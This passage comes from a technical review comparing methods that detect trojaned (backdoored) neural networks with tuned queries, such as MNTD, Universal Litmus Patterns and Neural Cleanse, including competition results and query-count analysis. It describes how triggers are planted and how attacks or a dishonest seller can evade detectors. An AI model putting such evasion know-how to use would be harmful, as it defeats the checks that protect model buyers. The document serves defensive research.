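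Xu and colleagues also compared MNTD with three methods designed to find poisoned training examples or suspicious inputs, adapting each method to give one score per model. They concede that this comparison is unfair to two of the three. Even so, one of the adapted methods, which requires the training data, beat MNTD on film reviews with an AUC of 0.96.

Kolouri and colleagues report best AUCs of 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet. On traffic signs, they tested two architectures separately and reached 0.90 for plain VGG-style convolutional networks and 0.96 for ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers. They also report 95.8% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet but don't explain how they set the decision threshold.

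The "Neural-Cleanse" baseline in "Universal Litmus Patterns" reached 0.94 on MNIST, 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on the VGG-style traffic-sign models. It was too slow to run on Tiny-ImageNet. The baseline is a simplified version of the original method. It assumes that the tester knows the trigger's size and drops the penalty on large masks. It also scores a model by whichever pair of classes is easiest to confuse, whereas the original compares each class with the others in the same model. A clean traffic-sign model has 1,806 pairs, a few of which, such as two similar speed limits, may be easy to confuse without any trojan. The simplification may still have made little difference on the smaller datasets, since Xu and colleagues got similar values for patch triggers with their own version, 0.92 on MNIST and 0.54 on CIFAR-10.

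### Trojans absent from the reference models

An attacker can use a trojan the tester did not anticipate, so Xu and colleagues tested the jumbo detector on several kinds that its reference models did not contain. Some used large trigger shapes, including an apple, a heart and a watermark, which change many more pixels than the patches seen in training. Others were all-to-all trojans.

Two further attacks do not poison the victim's training data. In a parameter attack, the attacker takes a finished model, computes a trigger suited to it and reconstructs inputs from it. The attacker then retrains the model on those inputs with the trigger added. In a latent attack, the attacker releases a model whose trojan stays dormant until the buyer fine-tunes the model for a new task.

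| Trojan | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch, as in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Large shapes | 0.97–1.00 | 0.89–0.98 |
| One pixel in each corner | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All-to-all | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Parameter attack | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Latent attack | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing against the all-to-all and parameter attacks, but reached AUCs of 0.95 and 0.84 against latent attacks. Xu and colleagues tested triggers split into separate pieces on data other than images, where MNTD's AUC was 0.93 on speech, 1.00 on electricity records and 0.94 on film reviews.

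On CIFAR-10, most of the unfamiliar trojans were easier to detect than the familiar patch. An all-to-all trojan changes the model's behaviour for every class at once, and a large trigger may leave broader traces than a patch of a few pixels. These tests are good evidence that the detector is not limited to the trigger shapes in its reference models, but they provide much less evidence of how well it detects faint trojans, including those deliberately made faint.

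In the parameter attack, the attacker retrains a finished model, so the trojaned model has a different training history from the clean ones. The detector might be responding partly to that difference. For the latent attack, Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by fine-tuning the reference models as well as the targets.

Universal litmus patterns were more sensitive than MNTD to a change of trigger. Kolouri and colleagues trained five patterns on traffic-sign models with 7 by 7 triggers and tested them on models with 5 by 5 triggers, which gave an AUC of 0.83. Training on 5 by 5 triggers and testing on 7 by 7 gave 0.80. When the sizes matched, five patterns had reached 0.88 on the VGG-style models and 0.96 on the ResNets, so a two-pixel difference in width lowered the AUC by at least 0.05. MNTD's reference models contain triggers of many sizes, which may be why much larger shapes affected it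 less.

It is hard to predict how far such results carry over to another change of trigger. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a different type of detector, a linear classifier trained directly on the models' weights, which requires full access to the target. When they trained it with one trigger and tested it with another on 400 small classifiers of clothing images, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. They also entered the method in TrojAI, a series of detection contests run by US government agencies. It scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds, but only 0.52 in round 13, where the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution.

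### MNTD in other hands

Qiu and colleagues reran the released MNTD code on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and also found good AUCs under the original settings. They then tried to use the detector for its actual purpose, which is to judge a single model. The released code sets its threshold at the median score of the test models, which only makes sense if the tester has a batch of models and half of them are trojaned. When they used the median score of the reference models instead, the verdicts were right about 50% of the time.

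A detector can have a nearly perfect AUC and still classify models poorly. For one MNIST meta-classifier, the median score was −4.69 for the reference models and about 16 for the test models. If clean and trojaned test models all score far above the threshold, the detector labels them all trojaned, which is correct for only about half. Such a shift doesn't change the AUC, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The shift probably occurs because models trained on 2% of the data give different outputs from models trained on 50%, though this separation of training data is also what makes MNTD's test realistic.

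Their second finding also casts doubt on the ranking. In the original experiments, the clean and trojaned test models all trained for four epochs, or passes through the training data. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean CIFAR-10 models for eight epochs and changed nothing else, the AUC for patch triggers fell almost to 0.50. Clean models scored higher the longer they trained, until their scores were about as high as those of the trojaned models. When the trojaned models instead trained for one epoch, their scores fell, and the AUC for blended triggers dropped to about 0.65.

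The detector may have learned to treat extra training as a sign of a trojan, which would explain why clean models with twice the usual training look trojaned. In the original settings for CIFAR-10, a clean reference model trains on 1,000 images for 100 epochs in batches of 100, and a clean test model trains on 25,000 images for four epochs. Both get 1,000 weight updates. A trojaned model gets more, because its poisoned images, between 5% and 50% of the dataset, are added to the clean ones. But the amount of training cannot be the whole explanation. Trojaned models that train for a single epoch get far fewer updates than the clean ones, so a detector that measured only the amount of training would rank them below the clean models and score well under 0.50. The detector scored 0.65, so it must also have been picking up something else.

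A real tester does not know how long the seller trained the model. Both groups also experimented with models that had not finished training, but a seller would normally offer a finished one.

The largest outside test was a 2022 competition at the NeurIPS conference. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes its detection track, which used 3,000 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. Each dataset had one architecture, so detectors were never tested on an unfamiliar architecture. To make the trojans hard to find, the organisers added them by fine-tuning clean networks and penalised any departure from the way clean networks normally look. They also trained the networks to ignore patterns that only resembled the trigger.

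MNTD had an AUC of 0.634 on these networks, compared with 0.737 for Neural Cleanse and 0.9998 for the winning team. MNTD's score is low considering that the labelled training networks contained the same type of trojan as the test networks. A careless implementation is unlikely to be the explanation, because three of MNTD's creators co-wrote the competition paper. In the final round, which used trojans made by one of the competing teams, MNTD's AUC fell to 0.498, while two teams detected the trojans perfectly.

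On the networks where it did best, the winning team in the detection track used no queries. It computed simple statistics of each layer's weights and trained a small model on them. Huster and colleagues later reached AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on networks from the same competition by sorting the weights and classifying them. The trojans had therefore left clear traces in the weights, which a tester with black-box access cannot see. It is unknown whether better queries could have revealed those traces.

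The competition also included ordinary trojans, in a track where teams tried to evade three detectors, including MNTD. The organisers report only the highest of the three AUCs, which was 0.941 for ordinary trojans in MNIST networks. MNTD therefore scored at most 0.941, compared with nearly 1.00 in the original paper.

Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on four large architectures, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. It distinguished the clean model from the trojaned one in only one of the eight combinations. They still judged it the most robust of the three detectors they examined, and MNTD the least robust.

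### Reference models and running costs

MNTD may have done poorly in the competition partly because it had only 250 reference models for each dataset, half of them trojaned, instead of 4,096. In a post on the competition's forum, *my baseline score < leaderboard baseline score*, ildefons (2022), a participant, asked why the published MNTD code gave a lower result than the leaderboard showed. The organisers replied that they had trained their version on all the training networks, while the published example set a fifth of them aside.

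Yet Xu and colleagues report good detection of patch triggers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with only 128 clean and 128 trojaned reference models, and the AUC rose as they added more. If about 250 models are enough for ordinary trojans, the design of the competition's trojans is probably the main reason for the low score. Kolouri and colleagues used between 800 and 1,000 reference models for each detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The weight classifier of Huster and colleagues generally needs about 50 training models per architecture.

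The number of reference models largely determines the cost. MNTD's 14 hours of preparation for MNIST come to 49,277 seconds, and each target then takes 0.0026 seconds. On the same task, Neural Cleanse needs no preparation but takes 57.21 seconds per target. For *n* targets the two methods cost the same when

57.21·*n* = 49,277 + 0.0026·*n*

which gives *n* ≈ 861.4. MNTD therefore becomes cheaper with the 862nd target model. If the tester also trains the 512 models that Xu and colleagues set aside for validation, this rises to the 969th. With only 256 reference models, preparation takes under an hour and pays for itself with the 56th target.

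All these targets must perform the same task, because a new task requires new reference models. A marketplace might have hundreds of models for one popular task, but an ordinary buyer will not. Having more classes favours MNTD, because Neural Cleanse runs a search for each class. Larger networks slow both methods down, so they may not change the break-even point much, but the reference models take far longer to train. At an hour per model, training 4,096 of them would take 171 days on one graphics card.

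Qiu and colleagues say that training a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to a good standard takes about an hour. They conclude that a buyer might as well train the model instead of spending 14 hours on a detector for somebody else's. That is right for a buyer with enough data, but the tester Xu and colleagues have in mind has 2% of the data and could train only a much weaker model.

Universal litmus patterns have the largest speed advantage over the simplified Neural Cleanse on traffic signs, taking 20 milliseconds compared with 30 minutes. The times are 18 milliseconds and 4 minutes on CIFAR-10, and 10 milliseconds and 3 minutes on MNIST. Kolouri and colleagues do not report the training time for the reference models, so any estimate of when the patterns save time overall depends on an assumption. If each of the 1,000 traffic-sign reference models took ten minutes to train, the time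 saved would exceed the training time after about 330 targets. It would take many more targets compared with the original Neural Cleanse, which runs far fewer searches.

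## Choosing how many queries to use

Both main detectors use ten queries or fewer. Kolouri and colleagues trained separate sets of one, five and ten patterns for each group of models and measured the AUC of each set.

| Models | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-style | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
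| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Going from one query to five raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.41, while going from five to ten changed it by at most 0.02 in either direction. On the traffic-sign ResNets, a single query did little better than guessing, but five queries reached an AUC of 0.96.

A single query has to work for every trojan in the collection. The trojans differ in their triggers and class pairs, so a pixel change that makes one trojaned model stand out may do nothing for another, or even hide it, and tuning has to balance these effects. The result may also depend on the query's random starting values, and with only one query, there are no others to compensate for a poor start.

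A rough calculation shows why the gain can stop so soon. Suppose each query exposes a fraction *q* of the trojaned models, independently of the other queries. Suppose also that an exposed model outscores every clean model, while an unexposed one is indistinguishable from a clean model. Then *k* queries miss a fraction (1 − *q*)ᵏ of the trojaned models, and

AUC = 1 − ½·(1 − *q*)ᵏ

For CIFAR-10, the AUC of 0.68 with one query corresponds to *q* = 0.36. The formula then predicts 0.95 for five queries and 0.99 for ten, close to the measured 0.99 and 1.00. Later queries add little because the earlier ones have already exposed most of the trojaned models.

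The formula does much worse on traffic signs. For the VGG-style models, it predicts 0.98 with five queries, but the measured value is 0.88. The queries probably expose many of the same models, and all ten seem to miss some trojans, so more queries of the same kind would probably not help much. For the ResNets, the formula predicts too low a value, 0.70 compared with a measured 0.96. Perhaps the single query converged to a poor solution, or perhaps the meta-classifier needs to combine the answers to several queries. Repeated runs could help distinguish these explanations, but Kolouri and colleagues give only one AUC for each setting.

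For the same reason, the fall from 0.94 to 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet is hard to interpret. With the 100 clean and 100 trojaned test models that the released instructions specify, an AUC of 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.019, so the fall could be chance. With 500 of each, the standard error would be about 0.008, and the fall would be weak evidence of a real decline.

Xu and colleagues used ten queries for every MNTD task and say that performance was not sensitive to the number of queries. They do not give the range they tried or publish a curve to support this, and their published curves plot AUC against the number of reference models instead. The ULP results make the claim plausible for five queries or more, but not for one.

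### What more queries cost

Each extra query requires one more forward pass through the target model, which adds little time when a whole check takes milliseconds. Training time for the queries and the meta-classifier grows roughly in proportion to the number of queries, but using ten times as many would add only about 20 minutes to MNTD's 14 hours of preparation on MNIST.

If the seller hosts the model, it can also matter whether the seller notices the test. Oh and colleagues point out that tuned queries are easier to detect because they look unlike natural inputs. A seller who notices a batch of strange images could use a clean model to answer them, and using more queries makes the test easier to notice.

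The more serious drawback of using more queries is the risk of overfitting. Each query adds one number per class to the meta-classifier's input, which makes it easier for the meta-classifier to learn chance features of the reference models that do not recur in new ones.

| Models | Classes | Numbers from 1 query | From 5 | From 10 | Models before the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
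| Traffic signs | 43 | 43 | 215 | 430 | 2,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The last column counts all clean and trojaned models, including those Kolouri and colleagues later set aside for testing. With ten queries on Tiny-ImageNet, the detector therefore takes at least as many input values as it has training models.

A single-layer classifier can fit any labels when it receives as many numbers per model as there are training models. With two numbers per model, each model is a point on a plane, and a straight line can separate three points however they are labelled, unless they all lie on one line. In general, *d* numbers per model are enough to fit any labelling of *d* + 1 models, barring coincidences. With 2,000 numbers, the classifier could perfectly separate all 2,000 Tiny-ImageNet models even if the labels were random, so a perfect score on the training models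 would not be evidence that the detector works. On CIFAR-10, ten queries give 100 numbers, enough to fit any labelling of 101 models, but the detector trains on 800.

This does not establish that overfitting caused the dip on Tiny-ImageNet. Five queries give 1,000 numbers there, enough to fit any labelling of 1,001 models, yet five queries produced the best AUC. A classifier that could memorise its training models may still generalise to new ones. Oh and colleagues, for example, predicted which of five design families a large image classifier belonged to. They had 19 classifiers and held out one from each family, which left 14 for training. With 100 ordinary photographs as queries and 1,000 classes, each classifier produced 100,000 numbers. Accuracy was still 90.4%, against 20% by chance, and rose to 94.8% with 1,000 photographs.

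The results with random images, which Kolouri and colleagues used for comparison, hint more strongly at overfitting. On MNIST, the AUC fell from 0.94 with one random image to 0.90 with five and 0.86 with ten. Additional random images probably add little information about trojans while giving the classifier more irrelevant numbers to fit. But on CIFAR-10 the AUC was 0.62, 0.68 and 0.59 for the same numbers of images, so the results may also depend on which images happened to be drawn.

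### Tasks that used more queries

Some related methods use far more than ten queries. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) mostly used 64 or 128 to predict what data a network was trained on or how accurate it is, and also varied the number on two tasks.

In the clothing task, each network stores one small picture of a garment by mapping the coordinates of a point to the brightness there, and the detector identifies the type of garment. In the accuracy task, the networks are small CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the detector ranks them by accuracy. Kendall's τ measures the ranking as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

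Kahana and colleagues compared queries tuned directly, as in ULP and MNTD, with queries from one shared generator, a small network that turns a short list of numbers into a query. The values after ± are the spread over five random seeds.

| Queries | Clothing accuracy, direct | Clothing accuracy, generator | Ranking τ, direct | Ranking τ, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.686 ± 0.043 | 0.805 ± 0.006 | 0.882 ± 0.010 | 0.926 ± 0.007 |
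| 32 | 0.764 ± 0.013 | 0.844 ± 0.006 | 0.884 ± 0.008 | 0.930 ± 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.784 ± 0.017 | 0.861 ± 0.004 | 0.885 ± 0.008 | 0.933 ± 0.005 |
| 128 | 0.808 ± 0.006 | 0.877 ± 0.003 | 0.889 ± 0.008 | 0.932 ± 0.006 |

Sixteen queries worked about as well as 128 for ranking classifiers by accuracy. Using 128 raised τ by 0.007 with direct tuning and 0.006 with the generator, no more than the spread between seeds.

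In the clothing task, accuracy was still rising at 128 queries, partly because each query returns a single number, the brightness at one point. The original pictures have 784 pixels, so 128 queries cover at most 16% of them. A CIFAR-10 classifier returns ten numbers per query, so ten queries yield 100 numbers, nearly as many as 128 queries in the clothing task. Comparisons of query counts across tasks must therefore account for how many numbers each query returns.

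In the clothing task, 32 queries from the generator scored 0.844, while 128 directly tuned queries scored 0.808. Kahana and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by the directly tuned queries, which did no better than random ones on these tasks. If a detector's performance levels off too low, changing how the queries are trained may therefore help more than adding queries.

Oh and colleagues, who predicted 12 attributes of digit classifiers at once, needed even more queries. With ordinary digit images, average accuracy rose until about 500 queries, although 100 gave much of the benefit. With tuned queries, it levelled off at about 1,000. With that many queries, the meta-classifier received 10,000 numbers per model and trained on 5,000 models, but its accuracy did not drop sharply.

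They also checked whether the choice of images mattered. They drew 100 different sets each of 1, 10 and 100 ordinary images and trained a meta-classifier on each set. The standard deviation between sets was at most about 1.2 percentage points, and the tuned queries beat all 100 sets at every size.

Trojan detection involves one yes-or-no question instead of twelve questions with up to eight possible answers each, so it makes sense that fewer queries are enough. But one query may not be enough, even for a yes-or-no question. The single tuned image for max-pooling was right 94.8% of the time, but the one for dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off neurons, was right only 77.0% of the time. With 100 tuned queries, the figure for dropout was 95.8%. Part of the difference comes from the method, because the single-image test used only the winning label, while the 100-query test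 used all the scores.

### Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers

ULP and MNTD send every target the same queries. An alternative is to choose each query based on the answers to previous ones. Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, compared the two approaches, which they called non-interactive and interactive probing.

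Their theory starts from a list of *n* functions, no two of which behave identically. A program is given the whole list and black-box access to one of the functions, which it must identify by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Herrmann and colleagues prove that *n* − 1 queries are always enough, even if they are all fixed in advance. This works because the functions start as one group, and as long as a group contains two functions, some input gives different outputs for them and splits the group. After at most *n* − 1 splits, every function is in its own group.

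Choosing queries one at a time does not improve this worst case. Suppose each of *n* − 1 functions returns 1 for its own special input and 0 for all others, and the last function always returns 0. Each answer of 0 rules out at most one candidate. If the hidden function is the one that always returns 0, the program has to try all *n* − 1 special inputs, in whatever order.

For other lists, however, Herrmann and colleagues prove that an interactive program needs exponentially fewer queries. As a made-up example, suppose a function's output for input 0 is a number *j* between 1 and 1,000, its output for input *j* is a bit, either 0 or 1, and its output for every other input is 0. There are 2,000 such functions. An interactive program needs two queries, the first to find *j* and the second to read the bit. A program with fixed queries needs 1,001, because it has to include all 1,000 possible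 locations of the bit, and also input 0, since the functions whose bit is 0 differ only there.

An interactive trojan detector might use a first query to narrow down the attacker's likely target class and a second to test that class. The theorems do not show that this would work, because they are about identifying a function from a known list, whereas a detector must decide whether an unseen model has a trojan.

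Herrmann and colleagues experimented with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory from step to step. In the interactive version, another recurrent network reads the answers so far and helps produce the next query. Interactive queries clearly outperformed fixed ones for networks trained to generate strings in formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The two versions performed similarly for networks that classify handwritten digits shown piece by piece, which are the networks in the study most like the targets of ULP and MNTD. Interactive training was also sometimes unstable, and none of the networks tested was trojaned.

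Interactive queries can also save little when five to ten fixed queries are enough. The tester can submit fixed queries in one batch, but has to wait for an answer before choosing the next interactive query. Interaction seems more worth trying where AUC levels off after a few fixed queries, as on the VGG-style traffic-sign models. The aim there would be a higher AUC instead of fewer queries. Kahana and colleagues likewise suggest interactive queries as future work to improve accuracy for a given number of queries.

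### A procedure for choosing the number

The useful number of queries depends on the task, the size of each answer and the supply of reference models, so measuring it is better than copying the ten used in the earlier work. The same reference models can be used to test each number, which keeps the computation low.

1. Divide the reference models into three sets, for training, for choosing the number of queries and for the final test. Use different triggers in each set and, if possible, different class pairs.
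2. Train a detector with one query, then with 2, 5, 10 and 20. Repeat each size with at least five seeds, so that the queries and the meta-classifier start from different random values.
3. For each size, compute the mean AUC on the second set and the standard deviation over the seeds.
4. Stop when the gain from the next size lies within that spread, and keep the smaller number. Also compare it with the largest size tried, because several small gains can add up to a real one.
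5. Measure the chosen detector once on the third set. Picking the best of several sizes on the test models themselves would make the AUC look better than it is.

Testing five query-set sizes with five seeds each would take roughly an hour at MNTD's 125 seconds per run on MNIST. Under this rule, the search would stop at 16 queries, the smallest number tried, for the accuracy task of Kahana and colleagues, but would continue past 128 for the clothing task with the generator.

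The spread over seeds does not include the uncertainty due to the choice of models in the second set. With 100 clean and 100 trojaned models in that set, an AUC of 0.93 has a standard error of 0.019, so a gain of 0.01 is too small to trust even if it appears with all five seeds. Adding held-out models would then help more than adding seeds.

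## Finding out what the trained queries respond to

A high AUC shows that tuned queries separate clean models from trojaned ones, but not how. The how matters to a tester because it determines which models the detector will misjudge. There are three possible explanations.

Kolouri and colleagues suggest that tuning turns each pattern into "a collection of a wide variety of triggers", so a trojaned network will probably react to something in it. In their explanation, a convolutional network learns combinations of an object's salient features, almost regardless of where in the image they appear, and poisoning makes the trigger one more feature of the target class. They offer this as an intuition and report no test of it.

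Another possibility is that planting a trojan moves the decision boundary (the surface in input space where the model's predicted class changes) even far from any trigger. A query would then be a point where this change is large, and it would not need to look like a trigger.

In the worst case, the queries respond only to incidental differences in how the clean and trojaned reference models were made. For example, MNTD adds poisoned copies to the clean data, so a trojaned reference model trains on more images than a clean one. Tuning can make the queries sensitive to any difference that helps lower the loss, whether or not it has to do with trojans.

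If the queries are collages, they should look like triggers, and a trojaned model's answers should lean towards its own target class. If they measure a wider change in the decision boundary, untuned inputs should also partly separate trojaned models from clean ones, and the detector should catch unfamiliar kinds of trigger. If they respond to the training recipe, the AUC should collapse when clean models are trained differently, whatever the trigger. A detector with ten queries could also rely on all three to some degree.

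### Could a query be a collage?

The trojaned models that train the ULP detector share only ten triggers, and a CIFAR-10 image has room for 36 non-overlapping patches of 5 by 5 pixels, so one query could contain every trigger three times. Yet the detector reached an AUC of only 0.68 on CIFAR-10 with one query, compared with 1.00 with ten. The other nine queries therefore probably contribute more than extra copies of the training triggers.

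The object fragments in the patterns might provide context for the triggers. In the attack that Kolouri and colleagues study, a network learns to predict the target class when the trigger appears together with features of the source class. A trigger next to fragments of the wrong object might have no effect, so a collage of triggers would also need pieces of every source class to work.

The test triggers are new, so a literal collage of the training triggers would not contain them, but it might contain near matches. Two random 5 by 5 patterns of black and white pixels agree on at least 20 of their 25 pixels about once in 490 tries. A 28 by 28 digit image has 576 overlapping 5 by 5 windows, so even an image of random black and white pixels has, on average, about one window that matches any given trigger this closely. Such matches are far rarer with three colour channels.

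The collage idea fits MNTD less well. In about a fifth of its trojaned reference models, the trigger is a pattern of random pixels blended over the whole image, and each model has a different pattern. No image can be a collage of some 400 such patterns, because their average is an almost even grey and two of them on a digit image typically correlate by only about 0.04. MNTD still detects blended triggers on MNIST almost perfectly. Perhaps the trojaned models react to any faint grain, not just their own pattern. A grainy query could then set off many trojans at once without being a collage of their triggers.

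### What the tuned images look like

Xu and colleagues show examples of the queries they tuned for MNIST models with patch triggers. The jumbo detector's query has mostly local patterns, so faint that the researchers multiplied its contrast by five to make them visible. The one-class detector's query has larger shapes that look like digits. The researchers speculate that the jumbo query is local because most trojans in the jumbo collection have small local triggers. They suggest that the one-class query looks like an ordinary input because that detector only has to fit clean models.

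This fits the collage explanation, but similar patterns also appear when no triggers are involved. Kahana and colleagues tuned queries to rank ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers by accuracy and found low-level patterns that they call "almost adversarial". Adversarial patterns are fine pixel arrangements that strongly affect a network's output but mean nothing to a person. Direct tuning may therefore tend to produce local structure whenever it has to separate two kinds of network. The digit-like query doesn't contradict this, because one-class training does not try to separate kinds of network.

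Kolouri and colleagues show ten patterns for Tiny-ImageNet but don't report how closely these match the triggers. The total-variation penalty, which favours smooth areas, also partly determines how the patterns look.

One could measure the resemblance by sliding each of a dataset's twenty triggers across each tuned pattern and recording the highest correlation. If the patterns are literal collages of the ten triggers used in training, those ten should match more closely than the ten held back. If all twenty match equally well, and better than random patches of the same size, the queries contain features typical of triggers in general.

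### What random queries can detect

The table lists the AUC that Kolouri and colleagues obtained with images of random pixels (noise) and, after the slash, how much the tuned patterns increased it.

| Models | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 / 0.00 | 0.90 / +0.09 | 0.86 / +0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 / +0.06 | 0.68 / +0.31 | 0.59 / +0.41 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-style | 0.61 / +0.14 | 0.59 / +0.29 | 0.54 / +0.36 |
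| Traffic signs, ResNet | 0.56 / −0.01 | 0.55 / +0.41 | 0.58 / +0.38 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.61 / +0.25 | 0.50 / +0.44 | 0.54 / +0.38 |

On MNIST, a single noise image detects trojans as well as a single tuned pattern. This suggests a broad change in the model, since the noise was never fitted to any trigger. The near matches described above could also produce this result, because the MNIST triggers are black and white, and the table alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

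On CIFAR-10, noise inputs give a weak signal. With 100 clean and 100 trojaned test models, an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.68 is well above chance. The two groups therefore respond differently even to inputs that look little like a trigger. On Tiny-ImageNet, the noise results range from 0.50 to 0.61, and nearly all of the detector's performance there comes from tuning.

The MNIST test with fewer poisoned images is more informative, because tuned patterns kept working at a poisoning ratio of 1% while noise mostly failed. At that ratio, the poisoned images should add little extra training and barely change the model outside its trojan. The tuned patterns must pick up something that remains when these other differences are small, which is evidence that they respond to trigger-like content rather than the training recipe. However, this result comes from only one dataset,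 and it is the easiest one.

MNTD's AUC fell by up to 30% without query tuning, but Xu and colleagues describe the results of random queries as not bad overall.

Comparisons with the two baselines show that tuning the queries helps, but not that it finds triggers. Random pixels are also a weak baseline, since they lack the edges and regions that image classifiers respond to.

### When tuning was no better than chance inputs

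Kahana and colleagues made a harder comparison, on tasks other than trojan detection. They noticed that analysts of unknown software often learn more by running a program than by reading its code, and wanted to see whether the same holds for neural networks. They first described their method, ProbeGen, in 2024 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025.

They used four collections of networks. Two appeared in the comparison of query numbers: the clothing networks, each of which stores one picture, and Wild Park, a collection of CIFAR-10 classifiers to rank by accuracy. The other two pose the same tasks with stored pictures of digits and with another set of classifiers, CIFAR10-GS. One rival method computes seven statistics of the weights and biases in each layer. Another, Neural Graphs, treats every neuron as a node in a graph and processes the connections with a transformer. The first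 two columns below give accuracy, and the last two give Kendall's τ.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR10-GS | Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs, no queries | 0.923 | 0.727 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Neural Graphs, 128 queries | 0.976 | 0.745 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| 128 directly tuned queries | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| 128 queries from a generator | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.957 | 0.932 |

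Directly tuned queries, the kind that ULP and MNTD use, did about as well as the graph method or better, except on digits when the graph method had queries too. They looked like a success until Kahana and colleagues replaced them with inputs that nobody had tuned and retrained only the classifier. For the stored pictures these were random points. For the image classifiers they were "Dead Leaves" images, synthetic pictures of overlapping shapes that have some structure but look nothing like photographs. On their project page, Kahana and colleagues describe the synthetic inputs as "equally effective". On clothing they were better:

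| Queries | Directly tuned | Random points | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.784 | 0.832 | 0.861 |
| 128 | 0.808 | 0.856 | 0.877 |

Random points alone recover about two thirds of the generator's advantage over direct tuning.

Kahana and colleagues plotted the queries for networks that store pictures of digits. Direct tuning had scattered the points widely, some of them far outside the picture, where training does not determine what the network returns. The generator placed its points on the digit. This failure of direct tuning is specific to networks that store pictures, but overfitting is a more general problem. In their measurements, direct tuning had the largest gap between performance on training networks and on new ones.

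Their remedy is the shared generator, *G*. Each query *j* has its own code *u*ⱼ of 32 numbers, and the query is *G*(*u*ⱼ). Training adjusts the codes and the generator together. The generator is a stack of linear layers with no non-linear steps between them, so a single linear layer could compute the same function.

The extra layers still matter because they change the steps gradient descent takes. The simplest stack has two layers of one weight each, *a* and *b*, which together multiply the input by *w* = *ab*. If *g* is the derivative of the loss with respect to *w*, a small step of size η changes *w* by about −η(*a*² + *b*²)*g*, compared with −η*g* for a single layer. The stack therefore changes *w* quickly when *a* or *b* is large and barely changes it when both are near zero, which tends to leave a few strong components instead of many weak ones. Kahana and colleagues cite earlier work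 on this effect as their reason for stacking linear layers.

For images, the layers are convolutions that double the picture's size at each step, which gives the queries structure at several scales. Replacing them with fully connected layers made the results worse. Restoring the non-linear steps also made the results worse and increased overfitting. On CIFAR10-GS, the finished method needs 3.41 billion operations, compared with 94.56 billion for the graph method.

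Kahana and colleagues also found that, on Wild Park, accurate classifiers gave sharp answers to the learned queries, with most of the probability on one class, and poor classifiers gave flatter ones. Entropy, −Σ*p* ln *p* over the classes, measures this flatness. For three classes it is 0.23 when the probabilities are 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006, and 1.10 when they are equal. The queries mostly measured how confident the networks were, since a classifier that received only the entropy of each answer still ranked the networks with a τ of 0.877, against about 0.93 for the full method.

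A trojan detector could also rely on confidence, which would be worrying because confidence also tends to grow with longer training. That would fit the high scores that MNTD gave to Qiu and colleagues' longer-trained clean models. Training a meta-classifier on the entropies alone would show how much of a detector's AUC comes from confidence.

Tuned queries clearly beat random pixels at detecting trojans, so the finding that tuned queries do no better than random ones does not carry over, at least not in that form. But Kahana and colleagues used 64 or 128 inputs, enough for random ones to probe a model broadly, while the trojan detectors use ten. Their random images also had structure, unlike random pixels. It is an open question whether ten Dead Leaves images would detect trojans better than ten images of noise. If they would, the benefit of tuning could be smaller than it appears.

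Kahana and colleagues also did not test their generator on trojaned models. With 128 queries, a code of 32 numbers restricts the generator, because all the queries must lie in a 32-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. A trojan detector with ten queries would not face this restriction, since ten queries span at most ten dimensions anyway. Only the convolutions and the way the layers train would constrain its queries. If the queries do need small, sharp, trigger-like patches, a bias toward large-scale structure could even hurt detection.

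### What a trojan does to the decision boundary

The boundary explanation holds only if trojaned models differ from clean ones on ordinary inputs. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) looked for such differences in 3,460 models they had trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They trojaned about half of the models by poisoning 15% to 20% of the training images, using 47 trigger patterns placed at random positions.

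Edraki and colleagues began with the classifier's margin, the average distance from an input to the nearest point on the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, which computes **w**·**x** + *b* and switches class at zero, this distance is |**w**·**x** + *b*| / ‖**w**‖. With **w** = (3, 4), *b* = −5 and the input (3, 4), the output is 20 and ‖**w**‖ is 5, so the boundary is 4 away. The shortest path to it runs parallel to **w** and ends at (0.6, 0.8). A real network's boundary is curved, so they used an existing procedure called DeepFool, which treats the boundary between each pair of classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats from the new position until the label changes.

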